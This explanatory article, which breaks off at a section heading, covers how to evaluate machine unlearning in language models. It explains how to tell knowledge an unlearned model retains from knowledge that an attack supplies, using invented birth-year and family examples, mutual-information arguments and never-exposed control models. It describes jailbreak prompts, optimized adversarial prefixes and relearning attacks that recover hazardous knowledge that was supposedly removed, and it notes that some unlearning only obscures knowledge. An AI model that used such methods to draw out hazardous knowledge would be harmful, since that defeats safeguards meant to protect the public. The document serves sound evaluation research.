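# Telling retained knowledge from knowledge supplied by the attack when testing unlearned language models

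## Unlearning, the attacks that test it, and why a successful attack is ambiguous

Machine unlearning is a set of techniques for making a trained model lose chosen parts of what it learned and keep the rest. The sure way to do this for a language model is to delete the unwanted text from the training data and retrain from scratch. That takes about as much computation as training the original model, so most research looks for methods that need less. These usually train the model a little further, after which it should behave as if it had never read the text.

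Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) list the usual motives for unlearning in *Negative Preference Optimization*. Models memorize some of their training text and can repeat a person's social security number or passages from a novel. A model that knows enough biology might help somebody through the hard steps of making a weapon. The EU's GDPR and California's CCPA also give people a legal right to have their data deleted. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) consider a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and doesn't want a chatbot to answer questions about her.

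Unlearning has to meet a higher standard when the knowledge is hazardous, because people who want that knowledge will work to recover it. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusal (jailbreaks). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that unlearning is safer than refusal because a jailbreak can't draw out knowledge the model lacks. This argument assumes that unlearning removed the knowledge, which testers try to find out by attacking the model and seeing whether the knowledge comes back.

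Suppose a developer invents several hundred people, draws each one's birth year at random from 1900 to 1999, and trains a language model on the list. One of them is Ilse Varnholt, born in 1953. The developer later wants to remove what the model learned about a hundred of these people, including Varnholt. Their entries are the *forget set*, and everything the model should keep is the *retain set*. The model is called the *original model* before unlearning and the *unlearned model* afterward.

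The baseline for unlearning is a *never-exposed model*, a comparable model never trained on the forget set. Maini and colleagues call it a "retain model", Zhang and colleagues call it a "retrained model", and *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) calls it an "oracle". A never-exposed model can only guess Varnholt's birth year. Its expected score is the *chance level*, which is 1% if it has to produce the year itself and 25% if it picks from four options. Perfect unlearning would lower the unlearned model's score to chance level without changing its performance on the retain set.

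### The test sets and methods that recur

The Varnholt list is a smaller version of TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, based on attributes such as birthplace, birth year and parents' professions. The tester trains a model on all 200 authors, then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors don't exist, the tester knows exactly where the model got its facts about them. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models.

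WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests real knowledge with 3,668 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues chose questions that are closely related to dangerous knowledge but don't reveal it. A question may cover a precursor to the dangerous thing, or one component of it. Researchers still use WMDP as a standard benchmark, as in *UnlearningSoup* (2026).

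Gradient ascent is the simplest unlearning method. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to make the training text more probable. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set, making "1953" less and less probable after "Ilse Varnholt was born in". Used alone, it tends to leave the model producing gibberish, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. They attribute this to weight updates that don't shrink once the fact is gone.

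Their own method, Negative Preference Optimization or NPO, lets the push fade. It minimizes

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_{\text{now}}}{p_{\text{orig}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

averaged over the forget set, where $p_{\text{now}}$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the unwanted answer, $p_{\text{orig}}$ is the probability that the original model gave it, and $\beta$ is a positive setting. With $\beta = 1$, once an answer has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability, NPO pushes on it with about 2% of the force that gradient ascent would use. As $\beta$ approaches zero the method turns back into gradient ascent.

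RMU, or Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, changes a model's activations, the internal signals it computes while reading. Li and colleagues train the model so that hazardous text pushes its activations at one layer toward a fixed random direction, while its activations on harmless text stay the same. This makes it hard for later layers to process the hazardous text. On the model Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the biology part of WMDP fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, while accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

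None of these training objectives measures whether the fact is still in the weights. Gradient ascent and NPO use the probability of the answer, and RMU uses activations. Li and colleagues wrote that their method, RMU, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a LessWrong post, describes the method as flooding the model's internal signal with junk whenever a hazardous topic comes up. A low score on the forget set could therefore mean that the model has lost Varnholt's birth year or only that it fails to produce it.

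### Three families of attack

An *attack* is anything a tester does to bring the removed knowledge back. The word covers some quite gentle procedures.

An ordinary prompt is text written by a person, who may rephrase the question, translate it, wrap it in a role-play or spread it over a long conversation. A common variant puts *few-shot examples* (solved examples) before the question. These attacks can work surprisingly well. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes an earlier attempt to make a model forget Harry Potter, where changing the question format recovered some of the material. It also describes hand-written jailbreaks that beat RMU after many automated attacks had failed. A judge can read such a prompt and see what it contains, but nobody can try every prompt, so a run of failures proves little.

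An *optimized input* is a string of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), or of the numerical vectors that stand for them, that a search or gradient descent has adjusted to make the tester's target answer more probable. The resulting string usually looks like nonsense. Li and colleagues tried one such search, GCG, on the larger model Yi-34B. It produced the correct answer from the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but only gibberish from the RMU version after 2,500. They took this as a sign of resilience, though they had tested only two prompts, one from biology and one from cybersecurity. Later that year, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) built a stronger search aimed at unlearning in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. It looks for a prefix that stops the model from recognizing the topic as hazardous. They optimized the prefix on six WMDP questions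 that the original model had answered correctly and the unlearned model had not.

The last family of attacks changes the model's weights. Some versions involve no training. For example, Łucki and colleagues also tried pruning, which removes selected neurons. More often, the tester uses a *relearning attack*, which trains the model further on the forget set, part of it, or other text, and then asks the questions again. This is the most flexible kind of attack because the tester can alter anything in the model, but for the same reason it can introduce the most new information.

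### The birth year comes back

Suppose the unlearned model fails a question about Varnholt, then answers "1953" after a tester attacks it. This could have happened in two very different ways.

In one version, the tester writes a one-paragraph preamble, such as an invitation to play a contestant on a quiz show, without having seen the list of birth years. The tester puts this preamble before a question about each of the hundred people in the forget set. The model gives the correct birth year for Varnholt and 69 of the others, whereas guessing would get about one in a hundred right. The preamble can't have supplied the years, because the tester didn't know them. Varnholt's year also can't be inferred from anything else about her, because the developer drew it at random, so the weights must have held it.

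In the other version, the tester runs a relearning attack on the forget set itself, which includes the line "Ilse Varnholt was born in 1953". After enough passes over that text, the model answers "1953", but so would a never-exposed model after the same training. The result is therefore not evidence that unlearning either failed or worked, because the test can't show whether the year was already in the weights before the attack.

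The first situation is called *retention*, meaning that information about the forget set is still in the unlearned model's weights. Drawing this information out of the model is *elicitation*. In the second version, the tester was *re-teaching* the model, because the attack supplied the information that the model then repeated. The final answer is "1953" both times, so it doesn't distinguish elicitation from re-teaching on its own.

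Many real tests fall somewhere between these versions. A tester might search for a string of tokens that makes "1953" more probable after Varnholt's name. The string would contain no readable date, but the search used the right answer at every step, so some trace of it may have ended up in the string. Or the tester might train the model on the birth years of fifty people from the forget set and ask about the other fifty. Those other fifty are *held-out facts*, facts in the forget set that the attacker never uses and on which the tester scores the attacked model. This test is much safer if the birth years are random, but real facts tend to be related, so the fifty known ones might help the model work out the rest.

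Deeb and Roger named this worry "reteaching" in late 2024. They objected to an established test that measured how many steps of training on the forget data a model needed before its accuracy returned. Because the test trains the model on the same facts it then scores, it may teach those facts again, so they proposed scoring held-out facts instead. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) extended the objection to the field's testing practices more generally, covering searched prompts as well as further training. They also criticized TOFU, which three of the eight authors had helped to build. They argue that current tests may overstate the success of unlearning in some cases and understate it in others, and they want testers to minimize the information that an attack adds.

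### What each mistake costs

If a method really did remove Varnholt's birth year but a tester fails it because of the relearning attack, the developer discards a method that worked and either goes back to retraining from scratch or keeps the original model. In practice, the developer may be more likely to apply unlearning more strongly, which risks further damage to other knowledge. Even at ordinary strength, Li and colleagues found that RMU kept college biology and computer science mostly intact but cut deeply into introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. The harm that the failed test seemed to reveal may also not exist, because an attacker who has to supply the answer gains nothing from the model.

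This ambiguity also harms research, though less visibly. According to Feng and colleagues, researchers using existing evaluations have largely concluded that unlearning is ineffective. If that conclusion rests partly on attacks that re-teach the model, a method that removes knowledge can score as badly as one that only hides it, and researchers can't tell which one to improve.

The opposite mistake is to see "1953", wrongly attribute it to re-teaching and pass the model. If Varnholt were a real person who had asked for deletion, anyone with the right prompt could still retrieve her data. With hazardous knowledge the consequences could be much worse, especially if the developer publishes the weights, because the developer cannot recall them and any recipient can train them further. A developer who believes the knowledge is gone may also relax other safeguards.

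Unlearning methods that leave knowledge in a model do pass weak tests. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports models that appeared to forget well under one evaluation but not under a stricter one, which showed that some had failed to forget at all. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) warns that a model can pass every test of its outputs while still containing recoverable traces of the knowledge. When Deeb and Roger scored only facts that their attack had not supplied, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same training.

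Wrongly passing a model is probably the worse error when a developer is about to release it with hazardous knowledge supposedly removed, but the two errors are closer to equally bad for a researcher comparing methods. In both cases, the 88% figure is a reason not to accept, without further evidence, that the attack supplied the answer. Anyone who claims this about Varnholt's birth year should be able to show either where the attack contained 1953 or that a never-exposed model gives the same answer under the same attack.

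## Three sources of a correct answer: the weights, the attack, and inference

An attacked model may answer correctly because its weights retained the fact, because the attack supplied it, or because the model inferred it from other knowledge. Even a model that never read the fact may infer it, and researchers disagree about whether that counts as a failure of unlearning. To tell these three sources apart, a tester first needs to know what it means for a fact to be gone from the weights.

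### What it means to remove a fact

Deeb and Roger base their definition on a thought experiment about whether the World Health Organization (WHO) began in 1948, the right answer, or 1949. In the imagined case, the WHO began in 1949, the training text gave that year, and the developer trained and unlearned the model exactly as in the real case. If unlearning removed the answer, the final weights should look the same in both cases, apart from the random variation between any two training runs. Somebody who inspected them couldn't tell which year the training text had given.

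The formal version uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights of the original model, and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has fully removed the answer if and only if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0.$$

If two years are equally likely, the correct year carries one bit of information. Weights that fully determine the year contain that whole bit. If someone reading the weights could pick the right year 75% of the time, the weights would contain about 0.19 bits, and the model would have kept part of the fact. Ilse Varnholt's birth year is one of a hundred equally likely years, so the full answer is $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits.

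This definition covers many possible training runs, but a tester usually has only one model. That matters little for Varnholt's list, because the developer drew a hundred birth years independently and each one serves as a separate small trial. For a single real fact, such as the WHO's founding year, the tester can only imagine a random draw, so the mutual information is more useful for reasoning than for measurement.

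Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to answers that are practically impossible to guess. Anybody who knows what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, but can't use general knowledge to choose between 1948 and 1949. Without this restriction, models that no longer retained a fact but could still infer it would fail the definition.

### Answers that a model can work out

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with an invented family. The fact to remove is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model has also learned that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband. Those two facts imply the first under the paper's family rules, which ignore stepchildren.

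Suppose a developer trains a never-exposed model on text about Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, but not on the sentence about Camila's child. As in the WHO thought experiment, if Camila's child had been somebody else, the facts about her husband or Wyatt's father would have been different too, and so would the model's weights. The mutual information between its weights and the fact is therefore above zero, although the model was never trained on the fact. A definition of perfect unlearning that a never-exposed model fails is no use to a tester, so Deeb and Roger were right to leave such facts out.

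An older definition, from *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022), handles them differently. It calls unlearning successful if nobody can distinguish the models it produces from models that some training process could produce from the remaining data alone. No such process can put information specific to the deleted data into a model. The definition allows a model to keep deducing who Camila's child is, because a model trained only on the remaining data could deduce it too.

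Wu and colleagues take the opposite view, that a method has deeply unlearned a fact only if nobody can deduce it from the facts the model kept. Otherwise, they call the unlearning superficial. An adversary could extract the two supporting facts from the model and do the deduction by hand. To test methods against this standard, the researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. They tried four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, on four models. Even when removing a single fact, the methods either left it deducible or destroyed more than 20% of the irrelevant facts.

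Later work tries to choose more precisely which facts to remove. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), Wang, Niu and colleagues use the Weasley family from Harry Potter as an example. A model may lose the fact that Ron and Ginny are siblings but retain the fact that they have the same parents. Their method searches the model for chains of facts that support the target fact. It measures a chain's strength by the model's confidence in its weakest fact, so weakening any one fact enough breaks the chain. The method then picks the set of facts with the lowest total confidence that breaks every chain it found. When they removed only the target facts, the model could still reliably infer them.

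These results show that a model can infer a correct answer, but I wouldn't read them as evidence that unlearning leaves the target fact in the weights.

Correct answers that a model infers from retained facts show that the developer drew the forget set too narrowly for the purpose. The developer has to choose whether the forget set includes the names of Xavier's wife and son, and a model never trained on the forget set will reflect that choice. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about retraining from scratch. To remove Spiderman from an image model, a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of him, but would still have to decide whether to delete photographs of people in Spiderman costumes.

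### Splitting the credit

Most attacks mix the three sources, so a tester needs a way to split the credit between them. Let $W$ be the weights of the unlearned model and $A$ everything that the attacker brings. Write $H(Y)$ for the uncertainty about the answer at the start, $H(Y|A)$ for what remains once somebody has seen the attack, and $H(Y|W,A)$ for what remains once they have the weights as well. The total fall in uncertainty is the sum of the two steps:

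$$I(Y;W,A) = [H(Y)-H(Y|A)] + [H(Y|A)-H(Y|W,A)]$$

$$I(Y;W,A) = I(Y;A) + I(Y;W|A)$$

This is the chain rule for mutual information, a standard identity that holds for any three quantities. The first term is the information the attack supplies, and the second is what the weights add for someone who already has the attack. Feng and colleagues want testers to set and disclose an "injection budget" for the information an attack may bring in, although they admit that their own measures of it are rough. The first term is a natural quantity to budget.

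The second term still lumps retention together with inference. Bringing in the retained training data, $R$, separates them:

$$I(Y;W,A,R) = I(Y;A) + I(Y;R|A) + I(Y;W|A,R)$$

The middle term is what the retained data $R$ add to the attack, and it includes the deduction about Camila's child. It is an upper bound on inference, since a model may have learned only part of $R$ or may fail to combine what it learned. The last term, retention, is what the weights reveal beyond the attack and $R$. It is zero for a never-exposed model, because its weights depend only on $R$ and chance. Giving such a model the same attack therefore estimates the first term plus whatever the model infers.

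$A$ should include only what the attacker had before accessing the unlearned model, such as written text, training data and any answers used to build the attack. Suppose an attacker asks about Varnholt, the unlearned model answers "1953", and the attacker pastes that year into a second prompt. The second prompt contains the answer, but the year should not count as part of $A$ because the attacker got it from the weights.

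### Prompts that contain the answer, and hints

The easiest case is a prompt that includes the sentence "Ilse Varnholt was born in 1953" and then asks for her birth year. The attack supplies all 6.64 bits, so the weights have nothing to add, even if they still contain the year. As with relearning on the forget set itself, the tester should discard the result and not count it in the method's favor.

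Some published tests include related material in the prompt. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "in-context relearning", in which testers give the model book summaries or background about the removed subject before questioning it. Whether this is a fair test depends on the questions. A summary of a novel supplies the answer to a question about its plot, but perhaps nothing about the wording of its first page.

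A hint supplies part of the answer. If the prompt narrows Varnholt's birth year from a century to a decade, it supplies 3.32 bits and leaves ten possible years. A model that then answers "1953" every time, and is just as reliably right about other people's birth years, has added the remaining 3.32 bits from its weights. Given the same hints, a model never exposed to these facts would get about ten people in a hundred right. An unlearned model that gets seventy right has clearly kept something, even though the attacker helped. A test that includes hints is therefore still valid if the tester allows for them, for example by measuring them in bits.

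A hint can let a model infer an answer that the prompt doesn't contain. Suppose a prompt includes the hint that Varnholt was born in the year of the first ascent of Everest. Any model that has learned the date of that ascent can answer 1953, even if it was never trained on text about Varnholt. A tester who only searches the prompt for the string "1953" will miss this and wrongly conclude that the model retained Varnholt's birth year in its weights.

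Bogen and colleagues describe a more troubling version. A developer retrains a model from scratch without one person's records but keeps the records of many similar people. A user then enters that person's address and demographic details and asks about their health. The model combines these details with patterns from the other people's records and answers correctly, revealing a private fact. Either source alone might reveal little. The retention term is zero because the model was never trained on that person's records.

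### An answer in scrambled form

The definition works less well for an answer that the weights store in scrambled form. Let $Y$ be 0 if the WHO began in 1948 and 1 if it began in 1949, and let $K$ be 0 or 1, chosen by a coin flip. The weights store $Y$ XOR $K$, which is 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. The attacker has $K$.

The same method works for birth years. The last two digits of Varnholt's year are 53. Adding a random number from 0 to 99, say 71, gives 124, and the weights hold only the last two digits, 24. Anybody who has the 71 can subtract it from 24 and add 100 to get 53, but to anybody else every birth year is still equally likely.

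Here $I(Y;W)=0$, so under Deeb and Roger's definition the developer has removed the fact. $I(Y;A)=0$ as well, since the attacker's number is unrelated to Varnholt. But $I(Y;W|A)$ is the full 6.64 bits. The attack works, but only on a model that learned the fact, because the number 71 is useless with a model that was never exposed to it. The definition based on comparison with retrained models also counts the fact as removed, because without the key the scrambled value looks like a random number, which training without Varnholt's entry could also have produced.

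Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the information that several sources give about a quantity into parts that include redundancy, which the sources share, and synergy, which appears only when the sources are combined. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) gives XOR as a classical example of synergy. If the prompt contains the answer and the weights also hold it, that information is redundant. The chain rule credits the shared part to the attack because the attack comes first, which is the cautious order for a tester who wants to prove retention.

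*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) uses a similar split to audit unlearning, but its two sources are the internal signals of the original model and those of the unlearned one. It counts what the two share as residual knowledge. On TOFU and on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter material, simple classifiers could still tell from the unlearned models' signals whether a text belonged to the forget set. This is evidence that the models retain a trace of the forget set, which no attack prompt could have put there. It is weaker evidence that they retain the answers, since the signals could identify Varnholt's entry without encoding her birth year. Because the attack isn't one of the two sources, the audit also can't detect a fact that can be recovered only with an outside key.

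None of the unlearning methods described so far is designed to encrypt anything, but a method that hid a fact by adding random noise would come close to the scrambled case if the developer kept the seed of the random number generator. Anybody with the seed could regenerate the noise and subtract it.

The definition needs a stronger condition. Unlearning has removed a fact if

$$I(Y;W|A,R)=0$$

for every $A$ that an attacker could prepare without access to the answer. With no attack and an unguessable fact, this reduces to Deeb and Roger's version. A never-exposed model passes. The scrambled birth year fails, since a coin flip or a random seed requires no knowledge of Varnholt.

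The words "without access to the answer" are needed because the scrambling also works in reverse. Suppose a never-exposed model has the number 71 in its weights for reasons unrelated to Varnholt. An attacker who knows she was born in 1953 works out that the matching number is 24 and writes a prompt that makes the model combine the two. The prompt alone reveals nothing about her birth year, so if $A$ is only the prompt, the chain rule attributes all 6.64 bits to the weights, even though they never held any information about her.

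Optimized inputs could work this way, since the string a search finds may be meaningless without the model it was fitted to. To avoid crediting the weights with information from the search, a tester has to include in $A$ the answers the attacker used. The first term then rises to 6.64 bits and the second falls to zero. The search that Łucki and colleagues built raises a further difficulty. As Feng and colleagues describe it, the search favors prefixes that bring the unlearned model's internal signals close to those of the original model, which contains all the knowledge in the forget set. Strictly, that gives the attacker access to every answer, even if very little of that information ended up in the prefix.

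A tester can show that a model fails the stronger condition, as happened with the quiz-show preamble, but can't show that it passes, because an untried key might still work.

### Whether the source matters

One objection to separating these sources is that a harmful answer does the same harm whether it came from the weights or from the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) make the best case for this objection in *UnUnlearning*. They imagine a developer who perfectly removes the concept of a tiger from a model. The model still knows about cats, stripes and large animals, because it needs stripes and size to understand zebras. If a user describes a tiger as a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. Even retraining from scratch wouldn't prevent this, so they conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs.

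The argument about filters is correct, but it covers only developers who want to stop a model from doing something. It explicitly excludes privacy, the original purpose of unlearning.

A deletion claim is about whether the model retains the data. Bogen and colleagues point out that a person's deletion request may have nothing to do with what the model outputs. If a law requires removal, keeping the data in the model may still break that law even if the model never outputs it, though it is unsettled how far the GDPR's right to erasure applies to trained models. A model that repeats a birth year from the user's own prompt has retained nothing, so the person who asked for deletion has no complaint about the unlearning. The person whose health status the model inferred does have a complaint, but better unlearning of their records won't fix it because the records are already gone.

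To assess misuse, we can compare how much information an attacker has to supply to the unlearned model with how much they would have to supply to a model that never had the knowledge. To get all hundred birth years from a never-exposed model, an attacker has to supply all hundred, or about 664 bits. With the quiz-show preamble, they get seventy from the unlearned model without supplying any. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) draws the same contrast for further training, where people with few resources may be able to elicit a capability that the model already has, but teaching a missing one takes more information.

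Bits are a poor measure of danger, though. One missing step in a long procedure may amount to only a few bits and still be the one the attacker couldn't find. For hazardous knowledge, a better comparison is how much time, money and skill an attacker needs when using each model.

The source of the answer also determines what a developer should do next. If the answer was still in the weights, a better unlearning method could help. If the model inferred it from retained facts, no method will help until the developer widens the forget set. In the tiger example, that means damaging what the model knows about zebras. If the attacker supplied the answer, a filter might help, but changing the weights will not.

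Deeb and Roger concede that safety does not strictly require removal. Making the knowledge hard to reach may be enough, and a model that kept it but resisted every jailbreak would in principle be safe. They prefer removal as a target because jailbreak resistance is hard to assess directly and testers have overestimated it before. They also ask researchers to state whether a method is meant to remove information or only to make it harder to access. A tester should get that statement before starting, because it can change the verdict. If an attack that supplies no answers recovers Varnholt's birth year after weeks of expert work, the year was not removed, but it may still count as hard to reach.

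## Giving the same attack to a model that never saw the data

A tester can rarely calculate how many bits an attack supplies. It is easier to give the same attack to a model that never saw the forget set and measure how much its score rises, since none of that rise can come from memory of the data.

### Four models, one attack

The full version of this test uses four models. The developer already has the original model and the unlearned model. The tester adds a never-exposed model and a *matched control*, which is a copy of the never-exposed model that has gone through the same unlearning procedure as the original.

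Running the attack on the original model tests whether it works on a model that definitely holds the facts. If the attack lowers the original's score from 88% to 30%, it is breaking models, and a low score from the unlearned model is little evidence that the facts are gone. The matched control is needed because unlearning often damages a model's general abilities and an attack can repair that damage (a later section gives the evidence). For example, unlearning might leave a model unable to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter from A to D. An attack that restores this skill will raise the score even if the model holds none of the facts. An undamaged never-exposed model won't show this rise because it never lost the skill.

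The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the whole attack before scoring anything, including its data, its number of steps and how many attempts the tester may make.
2. Score all four models on the same questions in the same format.
3. Attack each model with the same effort. Trying fifty prompts on the unlearned model and one on the control would make the control look more ignorant than it is.
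4. Score all four models again.
5. Compare the attacked unlearned model with the attacked matched control, and use the other two models to interpret the gap.

A developer may have stopped unlearning when the model's score on the forget set fell to chance. A never-exposed model starts at chance, so to make the matched control, the tester has to run unlearning for the same number of steps instead of using that stopping rule. The damage to the two models may still differ, so it is worth checking that both lost about the same amount on a general benchmark such as MMLU.

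The matched control can also learn answers during unlearning. Gradient ascent and NPO train on the forget set to make its answers less probable, so the control still sees the line "Ilse Varnholt was born in 1953". A model that has learned to avoid 1953 has learned something about her birth year, and an attack might extract it. If the facts are invented, the tester can prevent this by using the same names with newly drawn years in the control's unlearning. That should damage the control to a similar degree without exposing it to the true years. Any trace of the true years that unlearning left in the real unlearned model then correctly counts as retention.

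Here is an example with invented numbers, for a test of 200 four-option questions:

| Model | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 90% |
| Unlearned | 28% | 70% |
| Never-exposed | 26% | 41% |
| Matched control (never-exposed, then unlearning) | 25% | 44% |

After the attack, the unlearned model scored 70 and the matched control scored 44. This 26-point gap is a better measure of retention than the unlearned model's 42-point gain, which is what a tester without the control would report. The control gained 19 points without ever having been trained on the facts, so the 42-point gain overstates retention.

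Subtracting one gain from the other gives 23 points instead, because the unlearned model started 3 points ahead. If that lead is retained knowledge that shows up even without an attack, it should count toward the total, and the gap between final scores includes it. Here the lead is only six questions and could easily be noise.

If the tester treats the two scores as independent samples, the 95% interval for the 26-point gap is about 9 points either way. The scores aren't independent, since both models answered the same questions, and comparing them question by question usually gives a narrower interval. If the unlearned model alone got 62 questions right, the control alone got 10 right, and on the other 128 they were both right or both wrong, the interval would shrink to about 7.5 points either way. Neither interval accounts for random variation in training. Measuring that requires training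 another never-exposed model from a different random start, which might score 39% or 49% under the same attack.

The undamaged model that never saw the data gained 15 points. That gain could come from answers in the attack, from inference, or from practice with the question format. The matched control finished another 3 points higher. This might reflect repaired damage, but 200 questions are too few to tell.

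Finally, the tester can express the gap as a share of what the original model shows under the same attack:

$$\frac{70-44}{90-44}\approx 57\%$$

This *retained share* is 0% if the unlearned model does no better than the matched control and 100% if it does as well as the original.

### Why percentages don't subtract cleanly

Suppose, as a simplification, that a model either knows an answer or guesses among four options. The attacked control's score of 44% then means that it knows about 25% of the answers and guesses the rest. By the same calculation, the attacked unlearned model knows 60%. The 26-point gap between their scores therefore doesn't mean that the unlearned model retained 26% of the facts.

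If the attack supplied the answers that the control knows, retained facts can raise the unlearned model's score only on the other 75% of the questions, because the model already gets the rest right. If the attack is equally likely to supply facts the model kept and facts it lost, the model must have retained about 46% of all the facts to reach 60%. The same calculation gives 82% for the original model. Dividing 46 by 82 gives 57% again, so the retained share, unlike the 26-point gap, corrects for both guessing and this overlap.

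The correction depends on how much the retained facts overlap with the facts the attack can supply. If the attack supplied only facts that both models held anyway, the retained share would be 69%. That could happen if some facts are easier than others both to retain and to infer.

Accuracy also records only whether the right option came first. A model that raises the right option's probability from 5% to 24% has gained a lot of information but may still answer wrongly, and a rise from 90% to 99% doesn't change the score. The tester can avoid this by using *log-loss*, the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Log-loss is 2 bits per question for a model that spreads its probability evenly over four options, and zero for a model that is always certain and right.

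Log-loss also suits the chain rule from the previous section. If a model's probabilities are accurate, its log-loss equals the uncertainty that remains about the answer, and the chain rule adds up differences in uncertainty. Suppose that after the attack, the matched control has a log-loss of 1.6 bits per question, the unlearned model 0.9 and the original 0.3. The unlearned model's weights then contribute 0.7 bits per question beyond what the control achieves, compared with 1.3 bits for the original, so the retained share is 54%.

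Unlearning often makes a model's probabilities very inaccurate. Gradient ascent can push the probability of the right answer down to one in a million, which adds about 20 bits of log-loss on a single question and can dominate the average. The tester should first rescale each model's confidence using a separate set of questions. The tester should also check for log-loss well above 2 bits, the result of guessing uniformly among four options. A model that consistently gives the true answer the lowest probability still holds that answer, and an attacker can recover it by choosing the least probable option.

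### Running the attack again, or reusing what it produced

Giving the control "the same attack" can mean repeating the whole procedure on it, including any search or training, or transferring only the finished product, such as a prompt that a search found on the unlearned model. The two are identical if the prompt was written before anyone used the unlearned model, as with the quiz-show preamble, but they can give opposite results if the input was optimized.

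An attack string that also works on a model that never saw the data doesn't prove that the answers came from outside the unlearned model. Suppose a search on the unlearned model finds a string that raises its score to 70%, and the same string raises a never-exposed model's score to 65%. The search used the unlearned model's weights at every step, so the answers in the string may have come from those weights, like the "1953" that an attacker gets from the model and pastes into a second prompt.

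If the attack fails on a model that never saw the data, that is also weak evidence that the unlearned model retained the knowledge. A string that a search fitted to one model may not work on another, even if it encodes answers that the attacker used in the search.

Re-running the search on the control is the better default because that search never touches the unlearned model. It measures what the procedure can supply when the weights hold none of the tested knowledge. For a fair comparison, the second search needs everything the first one had, including the same questions, answers and any reference model. The search that Łucki and colleagues built uses the original model as a reference, so the search on the control needs it too. Otherwise the tester can't tell how much information leaked in from the original model.

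Feng and colleagues report a transfer result that is hard to interpret. They trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it had overfitted to the questions, then used seven of the questions to search for a prefix on that model. When they gave the prefix to the ordinary Llama model, without the extra training, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a searched prompt can inject knowledge of the forget set. If it did, the knowledge may well have come from the overfitted model's weights, and this possibility makes transferred prompts poor evidence that knowledge came from outside the models. The ordinary model had presumably also read some biology, so the prefix may only have elicited what it knew or made it better at multiple-choice tests. Repeating the search on the ordinary model with the same seven questions would help. If that prefix worked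 equally well, the overfitted model's knowledge probably had little to do with the gain.

Re-running also has a weakness, best illustrated by research that wasn't about unlearning. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, wanted to know how many facts BERT holds. BERT is a language model that fills in blanks, and the LAMA benchmark tests it on sentences such as "Dante was born in ___", with up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations. Prompts written by people got 31.1% of these facts right. AutoPrompt, which searches for a string of tokens, got 42.2%. The researchers' own method, OptiPrompt, adjusts the input vectors directly and got 48.6%. AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt both used about 1,000 facts for each relation to find their prompts, none of which were in the test.

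The 48.6% score may overstate how many facts BERT holds, because the searches could have picked up some answers from the facts they used. To check, the researchers fitted a Naive Bayes classifier to those same facts. This is a simple statistical model that counts which words in a name go with which answers. It got 24.6% of the test facts right without using BERT. For example, the word counts linked having "football" in an organization's name with probably belonging to FIFA, and the Chevrolet Impala with Chevrolet as its maker.

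The researchers then re-ran both searches on a copy of BERT with random weights. With OptiPrompt, this network answered 19.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 50.8% for the trained BERT on the same questions. Almost all of its correct answers came from prompts that made it repeat the most common answer. For the relation "continent", that answer is Antarctica, which is correct for 72% of the questions in LAMA. Even the trained BERT, when given the prompt from either search, answered that Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, is in Antarctica.

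A re-run on a poor control can understate what the attack supplies to a working model, which is a good reason to choose a control as capable as the unlearned model. AutoPrompt extracted nothing from the random network, but on the trained BERT, its prompts for six of the relations produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. So it had exploited the training facts, and the random network was probably too hard to search.

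Zhong and colleagues also split the test into 10,546 "easy" facts, which at least one control model had predicted from the training facts, and 23,493 "hard" ones. The controls included versions of BERT that the researchers had partly or fully randomized and then trained directly on the training facts. On the hard facts, OptiPrompt scored 33.0% and AutoPrompt 26.7%, so OptiPrompt's advantage doesn't seem to come only from learning the training facts better. A tester of unlearning can likewise look separately at the questions that the attacked control gets wrong. The researchers admit that a better control might have predicted some of the hard facts too.

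### When the control does as well

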